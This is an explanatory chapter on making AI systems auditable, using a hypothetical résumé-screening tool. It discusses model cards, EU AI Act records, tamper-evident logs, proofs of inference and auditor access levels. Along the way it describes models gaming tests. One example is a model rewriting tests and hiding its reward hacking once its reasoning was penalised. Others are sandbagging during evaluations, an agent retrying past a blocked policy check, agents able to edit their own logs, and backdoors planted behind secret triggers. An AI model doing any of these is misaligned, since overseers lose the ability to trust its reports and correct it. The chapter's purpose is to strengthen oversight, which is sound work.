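Two standard documents cover part of this record. Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that describe an electronic component's characteristics and recommended uses. A datasheet explains why a dataset was created, what it contains, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is unsuitable for and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* introduced model cards in 2019. A model card describes a model's intended uses, how its developer evaluated it and the results, ideally broken down by groups of people. Google has adopted model cards and compares them to "nutrition labels".

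For the résumé tool, a good datasheet would mention the three offices, and a good model card would report the true positive rate for each group. Both are summaries by the developer. An auditor can use them to decide what to request, but can't recalculate a result from a model card that gives only percentages.

Developers of well-known models have filled in these documents unevenly, and Grok 4 had no model card. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model, and that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as providing "essential information", including known limitations, and mentions that Google may update them. An auditor should therefore save a dated copy.

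Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more extensive, at over 90 pages. It covers independent external testing, the assumptions behind its risk assessment, and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. A few prominent releases can't show how complete the typical model card is, and length is a poor guide to completeness. An auditor with a list of the facts needed for each criterion can quickly see which of those facts a card omits.

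### How training can destroy evidence

Some evidence survives only if the developer avoids removing it during training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might rewrite a test so that its faulty code passes, and mention the plan in its reasoning.

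*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. During the run, hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

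*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes another figure from Google's safety report, which is that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have thought reward hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less often. The penalized run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. The reasoning remained useful, since the model still mentioned nearly 64% of its shortcuts at the end, but an auditor who didn't know about the penalty would have trusted it too much.

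Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers should follow the same rule, and their lineage records should list every reward and penalty and the text each applied to. The vendor of the résumé tool could easily make a similar mistake by penalising the model for mentioning career breaks in its explanations. The explanations would improve, but the model might still mark down the same applicants.

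A model's architecture can also reduce the evidence available to auditors. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model work outside the usual sequential reasoning. The more a model works this way, the less an auditor can learn from its written reasoning, even if nobody penalises that reasoning. A developer that chooses such a design should record why, and what other evidence auditors can use.

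### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act will make many of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. A system's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, starting with the system's intended purpose, its provider, the versions of relevant software and how this version of the system relates to earlier ones. The documentation must also include a plan for monitoring the system after release. The provider must keep the technical documentation, quality-management documents and declaration of conformity for ten years after putting the system on the market, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 18*.

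High-risk systems must also record logs automatically, so the provider has to build in logging before release. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, logs must be kept for at least six months, which is much shorter than the ten years for documents about how the tool works. The difference could hurt a rejected applicant who complains after a year, because the vendor would still have those documents but might have lawfully deleted the record of the applicant's score.

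Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and sign a declaration that it does. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own product. Verma and colleagues include hiring tools among the systems evaluated by notified bodies, which are independent organisations that EU governments designate to carry out such assessments. However, the amended Act's list of systems for which an organisation can become a notified body covers regulated products and biometric systems, but not hiring. The CE mark on a hiring tool will therefore record the vendor's own claim of compliance, which an auditor still has to check.

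The documentation is for public authorities rather than the public. Under the amendments, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can get it through the market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale. Journalists and academic researchers, who have done much of the outside auditing so far, don't have this right.

The amendments also postponed the duties on high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

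This exemption is a serious gap. The vendor could release a new version in November 2027 and describe every later retraining as minor. A regulator would need a lineage record showing what had changed to dispute that, but the Act wouldn't have required the vendor to keep one. An employer can close the gap by requiring the record in its contract with the vendor.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A vendor that starts its documentation now knows which topics to cover but has little official guidance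 on how thorough to be. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mostly delayed these demands without fixing the problem.

Under the amendments, small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may supply the documentation on a shorter form, which the European Commission has to create. How much this hinders auditors depends on what the form leaves out. A small vendor's system can still be used to reject thousands of people, so the form should at least require the data sources and test results.

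A vendor that builds its tool on another company's language model can't document everything by itself. The European Union now requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. When a business turns someone else's general system into a high-risk one, a separate rule requires the original provider to supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough to exempt the provider, so a vendor should read those terms before building anything.

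### Australia's auditability criterion

*Statement 4* of the Australian government's AI technical standard requires agencies to "provide end-to-end auditability", which it defines as the ability to trace and inspect the decisions and processes in a system's lifecycle. Its suggested measures include documentation agreed with an accountable official and a record of who modified a system, under what authority and why. The authority and the reason are valuable additions because ordinary version-control software records who changed the code and when, but not who allowed it.

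Agencies must meet the criterion, but the standard only lists measures that this "may include". An agency could therefore claim compliance with very few records, much as the forensic laboratories could satisfy a standard that only required them to "consider" a problem. The list also allows agencies to disable the capture of a system's inputs and outputs. Privacy can be a good reason to do so, but the standard should require agencies to record their reasons. Under a companion criterion, agencies are expected to track their experiments so that they can achieve similar performance again with the same dataset. Requiring only similar performance is sensible, since reproducing it exactly may be impossible.

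### Cost, secrecy and records written for show

Lack of storage is rarely a good excuse for missing records. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so even a hundred checkpoints need only 1.4 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters needs two terabytes per checkpoint, and its developer might reasonably keep just a few. Staff time usually costs more than storage. Software can save versions, settings and test results automatically, so staff only need to write a few sentences about why they made each important decision. A tool that screens reports of child abuse needs more of these explanations than a photo booth does.

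The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing records than against keeping them. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and suggest arrangements such as letting part of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Saving weights adds to the risk of theft, so a developer should limit the number of copies and control who can open them.

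Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason, though a less respectable one, to avoid keeping records. If an engineer writes that a discarded design had a smaller gap between groups but cost more, a rejected applicant's lawyer may use that note in court. Managers may therefore tell staff to discuss such matters only by phone. Regulators and customers can reduce this incentive by treating a missing record as a failure, as Kim and colleagues do when they give their lowest grade to a system whose assessor lacks access.

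Strict record-keeping rules can encourage paperwork that only auditors read. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects an audit may rearrange its work to produce tidy documents, whether or not they reflect how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

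An auditor can check for this by choosing one decision, such as the résumé tool's cut-off score of 70, and asking the product team to trace it to the test results and the person who approved it. If the engineers find the answer in files they use every week, the records are probably genuine. If a compliance officer instead produces a polished memo that no engineer has seen, with an edit history that begins the week after the vendor hired the auditor, the auditor should look for older evidence, such as emails and code comments.

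## Keeping a deployed system auditable

Records from before release can show which version of the résumé tool the vendor approved and why. To find out how the tool treated one applicant in March, or whether the vendor has changed it since release, an auditor needs logs from daily use and a reason to trust them.

### What to log for one decision

Suppose the tool scores an applicant on 3 March, a recruiter rejects her, and she complains in May. An auditor could reconstruct what happened from an entry like this invented one:

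| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02 |
| Input | Location and hash of her résumé file, and the text that the tool extracted from it |
| Model | Version 4.2, with the hash of its weights |
| Configuration | Cut-off of 70, text extractor 1.8, instruction file 12 |
| Output | Score of 68, with the explanation "gaps in employment" |
| Human action | Recruiter 14 rejected her at 16:40 without opening the résumé |

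A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure produces from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so the auditor can tell whether the stored résumé is the one the tool read.

If the employer lowered the cut-off to 65 in April, an auditor who knew only the current setting would think the applicant had passed. If the extractor garbled her file, the low score did not reflect her career, and an auditor could discover this only from the extracted text. The record of the human action shows whether it is still defensible to say that the tool only advises a person.

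The auditor can also rerun the saved model on the same text but, as with retraining, shouldn't expect an exact match. Results also vary with the software and the number of requests in a batch, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, which presents a system for proving what a model computed. When a model writes text, one changed word can alter all the words after it. The auditor should therefore rerun some undisputed entries first. If their scores vary by up to half a point, a new score of 68.3 for this applicant isn't evidence of tampering, but 74 would be.

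Someone also has to turn on logging. The noze company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives businesses access to AI models, doesn't log requests by default. A vendor that never changes the setting may not learn that its requests weren't logged until it receives a complaint.

### What agents add

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as a database or an email account, often over many steps. An agent version of the résumé tool might look up applicants online, rank them and send the rejections itself. A log of its inputs and final outputs would omit most of what it did.

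*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but leaves out that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the two entries can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way round the rule.

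The log needs an entry for every tool call, including failed and blocked ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that each entry include the instruction behind the call, the agent's permissions at the time, the tool's input and output, and whether a rule or a person approved the call. When one agent delegates work to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also recording the identity of both agents and the step that the request came from. An auditor could then trace a rejection email back to the agent that ranked the applicant, and from there to the recruiter who started the job. According to *Authorization Architectures*, these links take the most resources of any part of the log to record and search at scale.

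Leaving a single field out of a log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the agent may send a rejection only after a recruiter approves it. If the log has no field for approval, Nian and colleagues would call compliance "undecidable", and adding more entries wouldn't change that. The vendor can catch this before launch by listing, for each rule, the fields an auditor would need to check it.

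Much of this evidence passes through the harness, the code that runs between calls to the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the harness also assembles the prompt and compacts the history. If it replaces twenty pages of history with a summary, the auditor needs that summary, because the model acted on it. Long logs can still be hard to interpret. On a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best of three initial methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

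The added delay is a weak reason not to keep tamper-evident records. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for software that checks each action before it runs and writes such a record. But only two of the existing approaches they surveyed protected records in this way. An agent may be able to edit an unprotected log. *Authorization Architectures* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by agents.

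### Retention and privacy

A log detailed enough to reconstruct every rejection also holds the career history of everyone the employer rejected. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a yearly audit, since an auditor who arrived in January might find nothing from before July. The employer should keep log entries until an auditor has examined that period and the time limit for legal claims has passed. It can store the résumés separately, let fewer people open them and delete them earlier. Once a résumé is deleted, an auditor could still count decisions and check which cut-off applied, but couldn't rerun the tool on that résumé.

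Hashing alone doesn't make personal data anonymous. If a log contains the hash of a birth date, anyone can hash the 25,000 or so dates in the past 70 years and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing and store that number with the résumé. Once the employer deletes both, the hash can stay in the log, and no one can use it to recover the data.

*Authorization Architectures* recommends redacting sensitive inputs to tool calls. Redaction can hide the cause of a bad decision, for instance if an employer redacts the career break that led a hiring tool to lower an applicant's score. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a common ledger for events from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), deployment and monitoring. It leaves stronger privacy protection for sensitive logs to future research.

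### Why conclusions expire

An audit of version 4.2 isn't evidence about version 4.3. Even an unchanged tool can start to have different effects, because a recruitment campaign brings in new kinds of applicants or because recruiters stop questioning the scores. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a frontier AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend matching each review to how quickly its subject changes:

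| Subject | When to review it | For the résumé tool |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Every six or twelve months | Interview the people responsible and trace one release decision |
| Releases and incidents | When they happen | Test version 4.3 before it scores real applicants |
| Behaviour and use | Continuously, with software | Track pass rates, unreadable files and how often recruiters overrule the tool |

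Another proposal is live certification, in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of these changes materially, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until someone reviews the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer meets the conditions of its approval must apply to amend it.

Continuous monitoring can produce too many alarms. In the earlier example, 730 of 2,500 applicants passed in a year, or 29%. With about 208 applicants in a typical month, chance alone would keep the monthly rate between 23% and 35% about 95% of the time. If the software tracked ten such figures and raised an alarm whenever one left its 95% range, it would raise about six false alarms a year. Widening the range to three standard errors on either side, here 20% to 39%, would cut that to about one every three years.

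The wider range would still catch a sudden fault, such as an update that scores every scanned résumé as zero. It would be nearly useless for group B, which has only about 42 applicants a month, because the group's pass rate could fall from 26% to 10% without setting off the alarm. As in a yearly audit, monitoring small groups requires combined data and matched test résumés.

### What counts as a material change

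A material change is one large enough that an earlier conclusion may no longer hold. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on what should trigger re-certification of an AI system. Each audit therefore has to set its own triggers. For the résumé tool, they might be:

- a new underlying language model, including one that a supplier swaps in under the old name
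- retraining, or new instructions to the model
- a different cut-off or text extractor
- use for another kind of job or in another country
- permission for the tool to reject people without a recruiter's approval

A new colour scheme wouldn't require another audit, but retraining with 2% more data might, so the vendor could run every new version on the same 2,000 archived résumés. A reasonable rule would be to call the auditor back if more than 20 applicants crossed the cut-off in either direction, or if the new version failed any of the original criteria. The figure of 20 is arbitrary, but the auditor should set it in advance, like the audit's other limits.

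Each update should be compared with the version the auditor examined, not the previous release. If ten updates each reversed the results of a different 18 people out of 2,000, every update would pass a test against its predecessor, but 180 results would have changed since the audit.

### Hash chains

The vendor writes and stores the log, so it could edit an entry after a complaint. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous hash in each new one:

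h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Widely used hash functions produce numbers up to 78 digits long, but a toy version can show how the chain works. It adds the previous value to the new record, squares the sum, divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder. If the starting value is 17 and the first score is 64, then (17 + 64)² is 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 507.

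| Record | Original score | Original chain | Score after the edit | Chain after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 507 | 64 | 507 |
| 2 | 71 | 105 | 69 | 824 |
| 3 | 58 | 335 | 58 | 994 |
| 4 | 80 | 695 | 80 | 189 |

The second applicant scored 71, one point above the cut-off, but nobody contacted her. If the vendor changes her score to 69 to justify that, every later value in the chain changes. An auditor who wrote down 695 at the time now gets 189 and knows that somebody altered the log. Squares leave only 505 different remainders when divided by 1,009, so the toy function has 505 possible results, and the vendor could try different records until one gave 105 again. With a real hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to do this.

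The auditor needs its own copy of 695 because the function is public, so the vendor could edit the second record, recompute the rest and present a consistent chain. If the vendor's software sends the latest value to an outsider every night, the vendor can secretly rewrite only what it has logged since the last value was sent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors agents' logs on a blockchain, which serves the same purpose without relying on one outsider. It cites a 1997 report on "forward integrity", the property that someone who breaks into a logging system today can't forge entries from before the break-in.

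An intact chain can still be incomplete. Suppose a recruiter runs 70 résumés through a spare copy of the tool that keeps no log. The auditor could notice this by comparing the log with a record the vendor doesn't control, such as the employer's confirmation emails. If the employer sent 2,500 emails and the log has 2,430 entries, the 70 missing entries need an explanation.

False entries are harder to find. If the software records 69 when the tool's score was 71, the hash chain preserves the 69. Nian and colleagues rank digitally signed logs above hash-chained ones because outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. But a signature proves only who wrote an entry, so a signed entry can still be false. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts from AI providers because they come from the party that might be cheating. If the vendor hands over the model, the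 auditor could rerun it to check the score.

### Proving which model produced an output

A vendor that wants to keep its model secret can publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights. In a common design, the vendor's software hashes each block of weights, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Changing any weight would change the final hash, so the vendor can't later pass off another model as the original. Anyone can recompute the hash of an open model. If the weights are secret, the software mixes in random numbers so that the commitment reveals nothing about them.

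The auditor has to check that the vendor's commitment matches the weights used in the audit. Otherwise the vendor could commit to one model and submit another for testing. Customers also need evidence that the committed model produced the output they received. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can provide that evidence.

These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider reports that AB = C, where the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), those of B are (2, 0) and (1, 5), and those of C are (4, 10) and (10, 20). The checker picks a random vector r, say (3, 7), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

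Br = (6, 38)

A(Br) = (82, 170)

Cr = (82, 170)

If the provider had reported 21 instead of 20 in the last position, Cr would have been (82, 177) and the check would have failed. For n-by-n matrices, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes n³. A wrong C passes only if the random r happens to miss the error, and choosing r's entries from a very large set of numbers makes that extremely unlikely.

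In a full proof, the provider commits to the model's intermediate results before learning the random numbers that will be used to check them. The software derives those numbers by hashing the commitments, which avoids a live exchange with the checker. Masking keeps the values in the proof from revealing the weights.

Until recently, researchers could prove runs of only fairly small models. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in about 22 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works on a much larger model. Pogorelec reports its performance in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its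 provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg published results for Sable the same month.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
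| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The papers' overhead ratios aren't directly comparable because each paper used its own baseline. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and that commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

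Companies can also prove other claims about a secret model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to prove a benchmark result without releasing the weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 122 to 249 seconds to prove the calculations in fine-tuning for models of three to 13 billion parameters, and less than four seconds to check the proof. A vendor could eventually use a proof like this to show that an update involved only the retraining it had disclosed, though the auditor would still have to test the update's effects.

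### What the proofs leave to trust

Both FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks a different most likely next token from the original in 13.7% of positions on a standard set of texts. For FlashProve's version, Solberg reports 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the texts. The conversion doesn't necessarily make a model much worse, since two other models that Solberg converted stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But it could move an applicant across a cut-off, so the auditor should test the whole-number version and the vendor should use that version for real applicants.

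A proof may also cover less than it seems to. Solberg notes that FlashProve checks only one token by default, doesn't check random sampling, and accepts as valid a reply that someone has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, but about 19,000 of its proofs would leak enough information to reconstruct secret weights.

The proof software can also contain mistakes. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical bug in a library for OpenVM, a general-purpose proof system. The bug, which OpenVM's developers have fixed, let a dishonest prover forge one kind of mathematical check. Researchers have formally proved that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

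In Song's approach, the model runs as usual instead of in a whole-number version, and the provider later proves a random selection of its calculations, allowing for normal rounding differences. If half of the calculations were wrong, the probability that 105 random checks would all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is tiny even if the provider retries many times. However, at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving them by a factor of about 6.6. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using fewer checks than the default, so it is far from handling the largest models.

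An auditor who has the weights can use *TOPLOC*, which needs far fewer resources. It stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activity for every 32 tokens. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms. It would suit an auditor who holds a saved copy of the résumé tool, but not applicants, who don't have one.

### Attestation by secure hardware

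Some chips can run software in an isolated area that the computer's operator can't normally read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded at launch, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer. The résumé tool's auditor could publish the measurement of the audited package, and the employer's system could compare it with the signed one before sending any résumés. The package should include the cut-off and the text extractor, because a file that the server loads later may not be part of the measurement.

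This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The loss shrank with larger batches and inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead below 7% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

In return, users have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and its defences against attacks that infer secrets from details such as timing. NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee for the H100, according to noze. That exclusion is especially important when the suspected cheat owns the machine. A vendor that rents servers from a cloud company would need that company's help to carry out a physical attack, so the evidence is stronger than if the servers were in the vendor's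 own office. Brundage and colleagues mention hardware attestation only at their highest assurance level, among checks meant to withstand determined deception.

The right method depends heavily on the number of decisions. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If the résumé tool ran on the same model and each application fitted within that length, proving all 2,500 decisions would cost about $160 a year and take 64 hours on one GPU. The model would have to be open, since eight employers of this size would together generate more than 19,000 proofs within a year. For a chatbot with a million such requests a day, proving them all would cost $64,000 a day, so attestation or occasional proofs would be more realistic.

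None of these techniques shows whether a recruiter read the résumé. An employer should start with complete log entries and a nightly hash held by an outsider, since both cost very little. It should pay for proofs only if it has reason to worry that the vendor is swapping models.

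## How much access an auditor needs

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. If the vendor of the résumé tool claims that an applicant's first name has no effect on the score, an auditor can test this by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the first name. A frontier developer's claim that its model can't help an amateur break into a company's network is harder to test, because the model may have that ability even if the auditor's questions don't bring it out.

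*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine all of the model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, documents and the developer's own test results.

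| Access | Résumé tool: "names don't matter" | Frontier model: "it can't help hackers" | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Whether scores change when only the name does | Any hacking help that the auditor's prompts bring out | Causes, and failures on untried inputs |
| Partial internal access | Shifts too small to notice in a few answers | Whether the model or a separate filter refused | Abilities that training has suppressed |
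| White-box access | Whether the model infers sex from other details | Whether a little retraining brings out a hidden ability | What the developer knew and intended |
| Training data | Whose opinions the tool learned from | Whether the model studied hacking material | How the finished model behaves |
| Documents and interviews | Whether the vendor knew of a gap and accepted it | How hard the developer's own testers tried | How the finished model behaves |

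### What each kind of access can support

An auditor should accept no less than black-box access, the ability to query the finished system, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce very different models, depending on the settings and the random starting point, so an auditor can't tell from these alone how a hiring tool treats women. Querying the finished tool can show this, and also lets the auditor try situations that haven't happened yet. This is useful under New York City's rules for hiring tools, which require data from real use where there is enough of it and don't let the auditor guess an applicant's race or sex. If too few applicants stated theirs, the auditor needs to run test résumés through the tool.

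Partial internal access can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose the résumé tool asks a language model to answer "interview" or "reject", and for one résumé the chance of "interview" is 62% with a man's name and 58% with a woman's. An auditor who sees only the answers would need about 2,350 of them for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An auditor who can read the probabilities needs two queries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this precision among the benefits of grey-box access. Reading the probabilities helps less if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probabilities then depend on that reasoning, which can vary from run to run.

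White-box access lets the auditor look for causes. One method uses a probe, a small program trained to detect a particular fact from the model's internal activity. If a probe can recover an applicant's sex after the auditor has removed the name, the model has inferred it from other information and may be using it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. If probes fail to detect whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a collection of chats that show none. It isn't conclusive, since a better probe might succeed.

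The auditor can also fine-tune the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. If the frontier model writes working attack code after such retraining, it already had that ability despite its earlier refusals, and a thief with the weights could use it. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count the usual form of it as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do, rather than only label the access white-box or grey-box.

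Training data and training procedures help explain where a model's behaviour came from. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Its data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recounts that the company didn't detect the problem until 2019 and that the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about it much earlier. But clean training data wouldn't prove the frontier developer's claim, because a model may work out an attack from general programming knowledge.

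Documents and interviews are the best evidence for claims about people, such as whether the vendor knew about a gap between groups. They also save time, because finding the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months and the developer already has them. A written policy shows only what managers intended, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff about how they make decisions in practice.

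### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, mainly because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Suppose an engineer at the vendor has planted a backdoor that gives a top score to any résumé containing a secret code of ten lower-case letters and digits. There are about 3.7 quadrillion such codes, so trying them all at a million queries a second would take 116 years. With white-box access, the auditor can guide the search by calculating gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect the output, though the search may still miss the backdoor.

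A black-box auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the frontier model refuses to write attack code, the auditor can't tell whether the model or a separate filter refused. A developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. The auditor can't rely on the model to explain itself, since language models' explanations often don't match their reasoning. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none, because regulators may trust a system that nobody has properly examined.

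These are good reasons to want more access, but the paper surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much more auditors find when they have it. It also acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models, including prompts written by hand, are competitive with white-box ones.

### When black-box access is enough

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the value of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make.

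For one task, the networks estimated the difference between two groups' average results from 1,650 simple classifiers. With reasonably large networks, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap between groups is calculated from the classifiers' outputs.

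Access mattered much more for catching a developer who secretly returns the model's answer to a different input. Networks given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the classifier's last internal layer added another 0.06.

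The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The networks averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. But even networks with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie missing from their training. An auditor with deep access could therefore still miss a new form of deception.

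The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, so the exact figures won't apply to a résumé tool, though the general pattern probably will. An auditor who wants to compare pass rates should ask for more résumés before asking for the weights, but should run a saved copy of the tool rather than rely on answers the vendor sends back.

Black-box testing is also enough to disprove a safety claim. If the frontier model writes a working attack on request, the auditor doesn't need to see inside it. Deeper access matters when the tests find nothing and the developer wants to conclude that the model is safe.

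### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and scope into four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers:

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Takes on trust | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, written reasoning, word probabilities, filters on or off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new cyberattacks |
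| 2: moderate | At least several months | Partial internals, removable safeguards, samples of training logs, safety cases, incident records, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of results, gaps between policy and practice | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release rules |
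| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to every model, training data, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

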